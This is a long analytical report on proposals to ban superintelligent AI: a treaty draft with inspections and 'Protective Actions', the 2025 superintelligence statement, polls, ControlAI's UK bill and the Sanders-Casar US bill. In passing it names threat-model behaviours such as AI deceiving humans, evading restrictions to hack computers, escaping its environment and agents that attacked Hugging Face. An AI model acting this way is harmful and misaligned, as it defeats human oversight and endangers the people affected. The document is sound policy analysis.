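Under the agreement, a state that suspected another of cheating would raise its concern directly. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If that didn't settle the matter, the council could send inspectors, and the accused state would have to let them in within 24 hours. If the council found a breach, it could require more monitoring, take away hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the measures in Article XII.

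This procedure has a serious flaw because the council needs consensus to order an inspection or find a breach, and the draft has no rule that a member must abstain from its own case. The United States could therefore block an inspection in Texas, and China could block one in Guizhou. In the version on the book's website, a majority of the fifteen members would have been enough. The later version compensates by letting both countries run their own verification programmes using all the technical body's information, but an intelligence agency can't enter a building as an inspector can.

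Article XII allows any member state to take "Protective Actions", without a vote of the council, if it has credible evidence that another state, company or group is working toward ASI in breach of the agreement, or is about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, and military strikes to destroy AI hardware. The state should normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first, but it can skip these steps in an emergency.

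Under the article, force must also be necessary and proportionate, and the state using it may not overthrow a government or annex land. That state must spare civilians "wherever practical", publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and stop once the threat has ended. The other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these rules. The council reviews each action afterwards, but here too it needs consensus, so the United States or China could veto a finding that its own strike was unlawful.

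Suppose a country outside the agreement trains a translation model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.2. Under Article II, members assume that the country is trying to build superintelligence. If they impose sanctions and the training continues, a member could claim that Article XII entitles it to bomb the data centre. The country could argue that bombing a data centre over a translation program is grossly disproportionate, but it could not use the draft's dispute procedure, which is open only to members.

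A country leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Once it had left, the other members could use Article XII against it, as they could against any non-member. Scher and colleagues know of no earlier treaty that goes this far. They included the rule because North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

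### Objections and replies

The research limits conflict with scientific custom and free speech. A doctoral student who discovered a way to train language models with a fifth of the computing power could not publish it. She would have to report it to a government office for "inadvertent discoveries", which would keep it secret. If she deliberately continued the research, she would face penalties. A footnote suggests that states might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of ASI as a crime against humanity.

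Scher and colleagues reply that states already restrict research in a few dangerous fields. In the United States, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if they have no connection with the government. But the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped its best-known case, against the magazine *The Progressive*, in 1979. The comparison is also weaker for AI, because its basic methods are in textbooks and known to millions. The drafters hope that most researchers would obey the law and want respectable jobs, so the field would shrink without much policing. That seems likely for university and company research, but much less likely for a secret state programme, which would not need to publish or advertise for staff.

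Others will object to the concentration of power. Barnett warned in 2023 that an indefinite pause would require a worldwide authority with sweeping powers, and this draft comes close to creating one, shared by two governments. Those two could amend the agreement without the consent of the other members, who could only make recommendations. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the central control of chips and the tracking of researchers. They answer that a race to superintelligence is worse, because it might leave one company, and perhaps only one to ten people, in control of it. That is a good reason to prefer the draft to an unregulated race, but it doesn't show why two countries should hold so much of the power, and the earlier plan for fifteen members suggests that they need not. The drafters' practical reasons are that a small council can act quickly and that neither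 great power would join without a large say.

Scher and colleagues argue that states would attack a project they believed could kill everyone, whatever any treaty said, and that written rules would at least make clear what could provoke an attack and limit what the attacker may do. They cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges and was reportedly the work of the United States and Israel, and the two countries' air strikes on Iran in June 2025. These precedents show that states use force against weapons programmes, but not that doing so is legal. The UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a treaty can't take away the rights of a country that hasn't signed it. Iran also had no nuclear weapons. If a nuclear-armed country stayed outside the agreement, a strike on its data centres could start the kind of catastrophe the drafters want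 to prevent.

### Duration and political will

The agreement has no end date. Its preamble refers to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions", and the commentary suggests what would have to change. Alignment researchers would need several years of success and broad agreement that their methods would work on a superintelligence. States would also need strong safeguards against misuse and a single project that the whole world could monitor. Scher and colleagues think this might take decades. They treat the halt as temporary, so the draft is a conditional prohibition, but none of these conditions appears in the articles. Legally, the ban would end when the council agreed to amend it, which at first would mean when the United States and China agreed.

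Neither government is close to signing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still write that the political will does not exist (abstract of the version published in July in the conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI). The drafts differ on what to do in the meantime. A note on the book's website advises against starting with smaller steps, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time. The later paper outlines a gradual path as one possibility, not a recommendation. The two countries would first exchange information and set up secure lines of communication, then give notice of large training runs, and later accept limits. Gradual steps would be easier to agree on, but Scher and colleagues also warn that chips will spread and models will improve while governments wait.

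The same abstract describes the design as technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, though advances in AI could weaken it. One such advance may already have happened. In the longer paper, Scher and colleagues were willing to leave existing models in service because they judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors. The agents that attacked Hugging Face that summer needed no further training to do it. If Amodei is right, inspectors would have to monitor how people use existing models as well as what they train. The drafters say this would be far more invasive and are not sure it would work.

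## The 2025 superintelligence statement and the UK bill

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The statement is one sentence long, compared with fifteen articles in the MIRI draft, and tens of thousands of people have signed it.

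The institute launched the statement on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, among the first signatories. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, counted more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates. The statement's website later listed 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, put the number at more than 100,000, according to Hansard (2026), the parliamentary record.

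### What the statement demands and leaves open

In March 2023 the same institute asked for a six-month pause. The prohibition on superintelligence proposed in 2025 is conditional and has no end date. It would be lifted only if both conditions were met, so a method that every expert trusted would still be illegal if the public rejected it.

The statement lacks most of what a law would need. Its demand doesn't define superintelligence, although a note above it describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It doesn't specify who would enforce the ban, which work short of a finished superintelligence would be illegal, or who would judge whether scientists had reached a broad consensus on safety. Scher and colleagues cite a survey in which 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disaster. If that share fell to 5%, people would still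 disagree about whether there was a consensus.

Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, refused to sign. He thought nobody could turn such a vague demand into policy, and he asked how scientists could agree that superintelligence was safe if nobody could build it. He feared that the answer would be a single government-backed project with a monopoly on the technology. His question is hard to answer, and it also applies to Miotti and Wasil's treaty, which bars even its own agency from training powerful AI.

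Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* defended the statement's vagueness. He thought it was important for people to learn how many others opposed building superintelligence, and that a statement could show them this without asking for a particular policy. He read the demand as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of directly causing superintelligence, and expected a reasonable version to have little effect on AI development for the next few years. If Amodei is right that AI now helps build its successors faster, a ban as Mowshowitz read it might already cover some of what the companies do.

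The statement permits AGI under the definition in the note. A system that matched a well-educated adult at everything, or even beat nine people out of ten, would not outperform all humans. However, an AGI that could run AI research by itself might count as a forbidden step towards superintelligence on Mowshowitz's reading.

The institute has since made more specific requests. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, called on every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, hold companies and their executives liable for harm, and bar companies that can't meet basic safety requirements from the market. He also called for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all self-improving AI. He did not call for a ban on superintelligence by name, although a regulator that required guaranteed control could refuse every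 licence.

### Opinion polls

The statement's second condition, public buy-in, is easier to measure than scientific consensus. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and 64% said that superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The 64% combines people who want a permanent prohibition with people who want a conditional one, so it overstates support for either position alone.

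YouGov polled 2,344 adults in Britain for ControlAI on 16 and 17 January 2025. It found that 60% would support a law against developing AI smarter than humans, and 87% would support requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before releasing them. "Smarter than humans" could describe anything from a slightly better AGI to a system far beyond human understanding.

Both polls came from organisations that campaign for restrictions, and few respondents can have thought much about superintelligence before taking part. The results show that politicians could propose a ban without defying public opinion, but not that voters would still support one if it raised prices, eliminated jobs or took away a product they used.

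### From *A Narrow Path* to a draft bill

ControlAI had a plan for a halt a year before the statement appeared. In October 2024 Miotti, Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport published *A Narrow Path*, which proposed three phases. In the first, countries would pass laws to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, they would add international institutions to keep rivalry between states from undoing those laws. In the third, scientists would work out how to build transformative AI that people could control.

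For the first phase, the plan proposed four limits. Developers could not build AI that improves AI, AI that can break out of its environment, or "unbounded" AI, whose behaviour nobody can reliably predict. They would also have to keep their systems' general ability below a superhuman level. On its own, the fourth limit would allow AGI at about human level, but the first would make it hard to keep such an AGI lawful, because a system with the skills of a good programmer can help write the next model.

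By September 2026, several AI companies were calling for slower development. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti replied that simply slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat at hand". He wanted governments to ban superintelligence at home and then stop anyone else from building it. He made the same case in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), urging governments to act without waiting for another warning.

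Miotti is right that slower development alone doesn't rule out the disaster he fears, but a delay still helps if researchers use it to learn how to control AI. That was also the purpose of the 20 years in *A Narrow Path*.

His idea of international enforcement has changed too. In 2023 he proposed a world laboratory and then a treaty with an international agency. He now says a ban "does not mean a global regulator" and proposes a coalition of strong countries that would use its control over chips and "credible deterrence" against anyone who tried to build superintelligence. Such a coalition could start with fewer members, but countries outside it would have less reason to see its decisions as fair.

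ControlAI has given a draft bill to US congressional offices of both parties. Miotti says it would ban superintelligent AI and let other AI development continue, including for defence. ControlAI's British draft shows how difficult it is to distinguish superintelligent AI from other AI.

### The bill in the House of Commons

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. In *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025), he had called for a law "making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal". His bill is a private member's bill, meaning it comes from an individual MP rather than the government. He introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law.

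ControlAI wrote the text with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. MPs often introduce bills of this type before Parliament prints them, so the best guide to the details is ControlAI's own draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which matches the draft's except for one plural.

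The draft bill would prohibit "the development, deployment, and operation of artificial superintelligence systems", according to its long title, the formal summary of its purpose. It defines such a system as AI that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not compare AI with human intelligence. It would cover a system that could only hack if that system could paralyse the police and put national security in serious danger, but not a system that was brilliant at mathematics and posed no such threat.

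Nobody can safely test whether an AI could overcome the British state. The draft therefore also restricts three kinds of "precursor".

- Resources are measurable inputs to superintelligence, starting with AI chips. Large suppliers would record who uses their chips and for what purpose. The draft sets no cap on computing power.
- Skills are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. The draft lists hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology. A system has a skill only if it can use it without meaningful human control.
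- Accelerants are scientific goals that would bring superintelligence nearer. The only one listed is automated AI research.

The main offences and their maximum penalties are as follows.

| Conduct | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Developing superintelligence, or helping to | Intent or recklessness | Life in prison for a person; for a company, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
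| Deploying or operating superintelligence | Intent | The same |
| Automating AI research | Intent | The same |
| Failing to take the required precautions against improving precursor skills | No reasonable excuse | A fine that the Home Secretary would set |
| Hiding information from the authorities | Intent to conceal | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |

A company with an annual turnover of £20 billion could face a £2 billion fine for developing superintelligence, and up to £2.7 million more for each day it continued. The court would also confiscate the model's weights, code and hardware, and would normally order them destroyed. A developer could not defend a deliberate breach by citing the benefits it intended or its voluntary safety policy, so Anthropic's responsible scaling policy would not protect the company.

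Under the UK bill, the Home Secretary could send inspectors into business premises to test models without letting the company watch. If a system's capabilities became dangerous enough, the Home Secretary could order its developer to stop for up to six months at a time, even if the developer had not broken any rules.

The offences apply only to activities in the United Kingdom, but a training run counts if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work takes place there. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, could therefore break the law with a training run on chips in the United States if its British staff had planned it. OpenAI could build the same system in Texas without committing an offence in Britain. A British ban would thus do little by itself, and the draft requires the Home Secretary to seek an international agreement on a worldwide ban. The agreement should include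 inspections, rules for admitting new members and measures to persuade other countries to join. The government would have to hold or co-host a ministerial meeting every six months and report to Parliament each year.

Unlike the 2025 statement, the draft contains no condition for lifting the ban. Parliament could repeal the law at any time, but scientific consensus and public support would have no legal effect until it did. The draft therefore bans superintelligence indefinitely, even a safe one if it has the power to overcome the state.

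### Whether the bill would allow AGI

The draft does not mention AGI, and its definition of superintelligence would not cover an ordinary AGI. By contrast, Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include AI that merely matches human performance.

The rules on precursors are much stricter. Suppose a UK company wants to build an AGI that does office work as well as a competent employee. One copy could not overcome the police, so the finished system would be lawful. But the company also wants it to find its own clients, send invoices and rent servers with the proceeds. That is close to the draft's definition of acquiring money, which covers independently controlling enough revenue to buy infrastructure or services. The draft treats any activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill as helping to develop superintelligence. If the company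 deliberately trained its system to run a business better, its engineers could face life in prison.

If the skill improved only as a side effect of other training, prosecutors would have to show the company had been reckless. The draft would presume a substantial risk, but a company that had considered the risk and acted reasonably would be innocent. The fourth skill is just as broad, because it includes independently designing vehicles that can cause physical harm, as almost any vehicle can. The Home Secretary could reduce the problem through regulations, which must be proportionate to the risk. Courts might also read the definitions narrowly. As written, though, the draft could make most useful kinds of autonomous AGI illegal, along with some of the business agents Miotti says he wants to leave alone.

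The ban on automated research has a gap in the other direction. It allows an AI to choose the methods for an experiment if a person approves them before each important stage. For precursor skills, the draft disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement, but the research ban has no such wording. An almost fully automated laboratory might therefore be legal if an employee approved every proposal after a quick glance.

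### Lord Hunt's case for a moratorium

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a former Labour minister, raised the demand in the House of Lords before Sobel introduced his bill. On 29 January 2026 he asked the government to seek an international moratorium on superintelligence, a conditional prohibition meant to let development continue only in "a safe and controllable manner".

Hunt compared superintelligence with research on human embryos. In the 1980s, a committee under Mary Warnock proposed a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos alive in the laboratory. At the time, scientists could manage only two days. The rule became a model for other countries and gave British researchers a settled framework. Hunt thought Britain could gain the same advantage by setting rules for superintelligence before anyone built it. The comparison supports acting early, but the 14-day rule was unusually easy to apply because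 it only required counting days. It also hardly restricted researchers at first, whereas AI companies are already spending heavily to reach superintelligence.

In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt pointed to Britain's part in negotiating the treaties on nuclear proliferation, chemical weapons and land mines. He also quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in Davos that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, told the Lords that every country had signed the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer within two years. The protocol is still an encouraging precedent, but it had only a few dozen signatories at first and was not universally ratified until 2009.

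Several peers doubted that a moratorium could work. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, considered it highly desirable but impossible while President Trump was in office. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, thought it unenforceable. Lord Markham, another Conservative, feared that a one-sided moratorium would let North Korea or al-Qaeda develop superintelligence first, because it needs fewer resources than nuclear weapons and is easier to hide. His comparison fits today's largest training runs poorly, since their electricity use alone is hard to hide, but it would become more accurate as training methods improved. Hunt had asked for an international agreement, so Markham's objection applies mainly to Britain acting alone.

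Des Browne (2026), a former defence secretary, has since argued that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control, so all governments should be able to accept a prohibition. His argument works for governments that share his view of the danger, but a government that believes it could control superintelligence has a strong reason to refuse.

Tarassenko also explained what a ban on superintelligence would leave lawful, using a Google DeepMind scale that rates general AI from level 1, roughly equal to an unskilled person, to level 5, which outperforms everyone. A moratorium that began at level 5 would allow general AI up to level 4, which is better than 99% of skilled adults. Tarassenko thought general AI was still at level 1 and would probably reach level 2 with the next generation of models. He asked the government to consult on regulating it and on compulsory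 safety tests, but not to ban it.

### The government's position and the bill's prospects

Baroness Lloyd, the minister who answered Hunt, did not take up his request. She said that existing regulators would supervise most AI where people use it, and that the AI Security Institute, a government body, had already tested more than 30 models. The companies take part in those tests voluntarily.

The government also declined to support Sobel's bill, saying it was not the "right approach" (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). It was considering narrower measures against national security risks. Three days later it rejected a separate proposal for an emergency power to shut down AI systems. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not stop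 people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. This is a fair objection to a purely national ban, but it is less convincing against a bill that would oblige the government to seek a worldwide one.

The same day, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also asked him to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue an international agreement. More than 125 parliamentarians support ControlAI's broader campaign, but that figure doesn't measure support for the bill. According to Fortune (2026), the campaign aims to have superintelligence formally recognized as a threat to national and global security.

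The bill has little chance of becoming law. The Commons scheduled its second reading, the first debate on its principles, for Friday 13 November. MPs consider private members' bills on only a few Fridays in each session, and bills drawn in a ballot come first. If there is no time for a debate, a single MP can block a bill by objecting. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicts no new government programme of legislation before late 2027. Sobel could ask for another date during the session, but he would still need the government to give the bill time.

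On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and that self-improving systems had come much closer in recent months. He wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, with human control at every level of development, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). This partly meets the signatories' second request. He did not propose to ban superintelligence or AGI, and any compact would need the agreement of the United States, whose president has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

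## The US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Sobel introduced his bill in London five days later. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its model Astra, which Brockman said might be powerful enough to count as AGI.

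Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and systems with certain dangerous abilities, and would place a temporary pause on the largest models. The ban and the pause would end in different ways.

### The permanent ban

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The ban would have no end date, and neither scientific consensus nor public support would lift it, so Congress would have to pass another law to end it.

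A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. But a system that could disempower humanity might also be able to prevent its own destruction, so the bill also bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason reports that the bill lists six of these and that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. Companies couldn't use such a system internally either.

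Reason and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them describe five of the banned abilities:

- automating AI research and development, or greatly accelerating it
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

### The pause on large models

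The pause would apply to "advanced" AI systems, which the House bill generally defines as those trained with at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The head of the new department would adjust this threshold every year. Because the count includes integer operations, developers couldn't avoid the pause by switching from floating-point to integer arithmetic, as they could under Miotti and Wasil's definition.

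During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not yet on the market. The pause would not remove models already on the market, but their developers could not modify them, even to upgrade them. Read literally, this would also prevent a company from fine-tuning a model to repair a flaw in its safeguards.

The threshold is ten times higher than MIRI's training cap. By Epoch AI's estimates, the pause would have covered GPT-4, GPT-5 and Grok 4, but not DeepSeek-V3.2 or Kimi K2.5, which score almost as high as GPT-5 on Epoch's index. By the same estimates, an American company could use up to about 1.7 times Kimi K2.5's training compute during the pause, provided the model had none of the banned abilities.

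The pause would start immediately and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This condition depends on the government's readiness, not the safety of AI, and a president has a good deal of influence over it. A president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one who disliked the pause could quickly fill them with people who would write weak rules.

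### Licences, inspections and penalties

After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would submit its plans before starting development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public. The department would inspect frontier systems before release and monitor them throughout their life. It could order a company to modify a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

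This resembles Aguirre's licensing scheme, except that no amount of evidence would earn permission for superintelligence or for a system with a banned ability.

The penalties depend on who breaks the law:

- Certain company decision-makers, and individuals not affiliated with a company, could face fines and up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations. The sponsors compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.
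- Other people could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry.
- Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that a company would have to dissolve, lose its charter and permanently stop doing business. The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation.

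These penalties could deter a company that liability alone would not, because an executive facing 20 years in prison has a personal reason to obey. But harsh penalties also give a company a reason to avoid testing its models thoroughly, since a test that reveals a banned ability creates evidence against the company. The recklessness standard could reduce this problem, because a court could treat a deliberate refusal to test as reckless. Regular inspections would also help.

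The new department would work with the State Department to seek international agreements against superintelligence. The sponsors also want to use export controls and coordination with allies. The domestic rules would apply even before any of this was in place, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a compulsory pause without an international agreement. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and a pause that lasted until a new department was running could easily be longer than that.

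### "Match or exceed" or "exceed"

When Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September, they issued a summary that described superintelligence broadly enough to cover AGI. Their press release of the same day, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described it more narrowly. They had dropped the broader description by the time they introduced the bill, in the 23 September release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

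| Document | Performance compared with people | Range of abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Press release, 3 September | Surpasses | Not stated |
| Summary, 3 September | Matches or exceeds | A broad range of domains or tasks |
| Press release, 23 September | Exceeds | Most domains |
| Introduced bill, as Stan describes it | Exceeds | Most domains or tasks |

The Standard also describes the House bill as covering AI that "surpasses" human abilities across most fields, so the narrower wording applies. An AI that only matched human performance would have counted as superintelligence under the summary, but it doesn't under the introduced bill. Anyone who calls the bill an AGI ban because of the phrase "match or exceed" is relying on a description that the sponsors replaced.

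The change matters less than it seems, because AI systems are much better at some things than others. Suppose regulators divide human cognition into ten domains, and a new system matches a well-educated adult in four and does better in the other six. It is AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, and it is also superintelligence under the bill because it exceeds human performance in most domains. By the time developers raise a model's weakest abilities to human level, its strongest will probably be far above that level. An AGI would fall outside the bill's definition only if it stayed close to human level in at least half the domains.

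The definition could cover systems that fall short of AGI. A model that outperformed people in nine domains but had almost no long-term memory would fail Hendrycks and colleagues' test, yet it would count as superintelligence under the bill. The word "human" leaves unclear whether a system should be compared with an ordinary adult or with the best experts in each field, and the ban would begin much later if a court chose the experts.

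The ban on precursors would cover most of what the definition missed. An AGI as versatile as a well-educated adult could learn to do an AI researcher's job, and many copies of it could automate the research. A developer would find it hard to leave this ability out of an AGI, because AI research depends on programming, mathematics and planning, and an AGI is supposed to be good at nearly everything.

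The table applies the bill's rules to four invented systems.

| System | Ban on superintelligence | Ban on precursors | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot already on sale, trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Does not apply | Applies if it can hack, deceive people or automate AI research | It can stay on sale, but nobody may modify it |
| An AGI that only equals people, trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Does not apply | Almost certainly applies | Does not apply |
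| A model that designs proteins, trained with 10²³ FLOP | Does not apply | Applies if it makes biological weapons easier to design | Does not apply |
| An agent that outperforms people in most fields, trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Applies | Almost certainly applies | Applies |

The 10²⁵ threshold determines which systems the pause covers, while both permanent bans depend on what a system can do, regardless of compute. The bill would therefore outlaw nearly every realistic kind of AGI indefinitely, through a list of abilities rather than by name. "AGI ban" describes its probable effect fairly well, but it is not strictly a full ban, because an AGI that showed none of the listed abilities and did not exceed people in most domains would be legal.

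### Whether it would outlaw today's models

Del Schlangen argued in Reason on 19 November that the bill would criminalise AI that companies already use. His best evidence is a September press release in which the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, wrote that AI models can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of banned characteristics.

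Schlangen also cites an assessment published in November, in which METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. People could argue about whether a doubling means that AI "greatly" accelerates research. But the bill also covers systems that "automate" research, without setting a minimum amount. For example, a prosecutor could say that an AI system that runs routine experiments for a human researcher automates part of the process.

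The sponsors said the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including AI's ability to develop new AI in place of people, so they apparently mean it to affect existing systems. They regard the summer's incidents as proof that companies can't control the models they have. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a company could keep a model once those capabilities were removed.

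During the bill's pause, nobody could modify a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, and under its ban on precursors, nobody could possess a model that can hack. A company whose frontier model had this ability could neither keep the model nor remove the ability, so its only lawful choice might be to delete the model. Casar, who has spoken of his hopes for medical breakthroughs, has stressed that the bill would not pause all AI systems. That is true of the pause, but the ban on precursors has no minimum model size. Congress could solve much of the problem by giving companies time to remove banned abilities and by specifying how strong an ability must be to count.

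More broadly, Schlangen objects that the bill would punish developers for what their systems could do rather than for harm they have done. Many laws do this for dangerous objects. For example, a person can go to prison for possessing a bomb that never explodes. But deception is usually harder to identify than a bomb because it is a matter of degree. Almost any chatbot can bluff in a card game, so a ban on every system that can do so would cover nearly the whole industry.

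He also objects that people could go to prison for reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, a person is usually reckless if they know of a serious risk and take it without good reason. Developers can't reliably predict a model's abilities before training, so an executive who approves a large training run knows that it might produce a banned model. But if the law punished only intentional violations, a company could protect itself by never checking what its models could do. Clear compulsory tests would help with both problems, because an executive who had run them could show that the company took reasonable care.

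Other critics share the sponsors' fears. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he wanted "a more measured approach". Some employees of AI companies support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, considers superintelligence a gamble nobody should take, because it could turn out very well or very badly. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thought the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

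A ban would also harm people outside the industry. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce the House bill, called for a ban in November. A man who claimed to have terminal lung cancer replied on X, asking her to reconsider because medical research using AI might save his life. The pause would not affect specialised biology models if they stayed as small as they are now, but the ban on precursors might, because a model that is good at designing medicines may also be good at designing poisons.

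### Narrower bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed testing instead of a ban in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, S. 2938. The bill would set up a programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days to test advanced AI, including through classified tests and attempts to break the AI's safeguards. The department would also develop ways to contain dangerous systems and help Congress assess the risk of superintelligence. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Congress Docket. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes the programme as assessing systems that could "match or exceed" human cognition across most domains, which is close to the wording in Sanders and Casar's first summary. A broad definition does less damage in a testing law, where a borderline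 system gets an extra examination, than in a ban, where it could decide whether someone goes to prison. The Senate had not debated S. 2938 on the floor by June 2026.

Sanders had earlier called for a halt to building AI data centres. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, from March, would impose that halt but still let companies train models in the data centres they already have.

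Since September, the idea of banning only self-improving AI has gained ground. Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans to introduce a Human Control Over AI Act. The act would ban such systems until federal safeguards exist and would add criminal penalties. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) describes this as a temporary ban within a wider package of AI regulation. The ban would be conditional, since it would end once the safeguards were ready. AGI would remain legal if people, rather than self-improving AI, did the research that led to it.

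Casar has also called for a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI). He posted "Ban RSI" in November, then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject should be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. He would restrict self-improvement until people had better control of the situation. Asked how this would work, he pointed to his existing bill, but according to Schlangen, that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. A narrower bill would need a definition that distinguishes an AI that improves its successor from a programming tool that helps an engineer do so. Amodei's waiting period would raise a similar question about which research counts.

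### Prospects in Congress

The House bill went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform and the Senate bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Neither had left committee by November. Republicans controlled both chambers when the bill was introduced, so its sponsors treated it partly as an election issue. Sanders said that candidates had "got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). On a press call, he and Casar said the bill should be a top priority if Democrats won Congress (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

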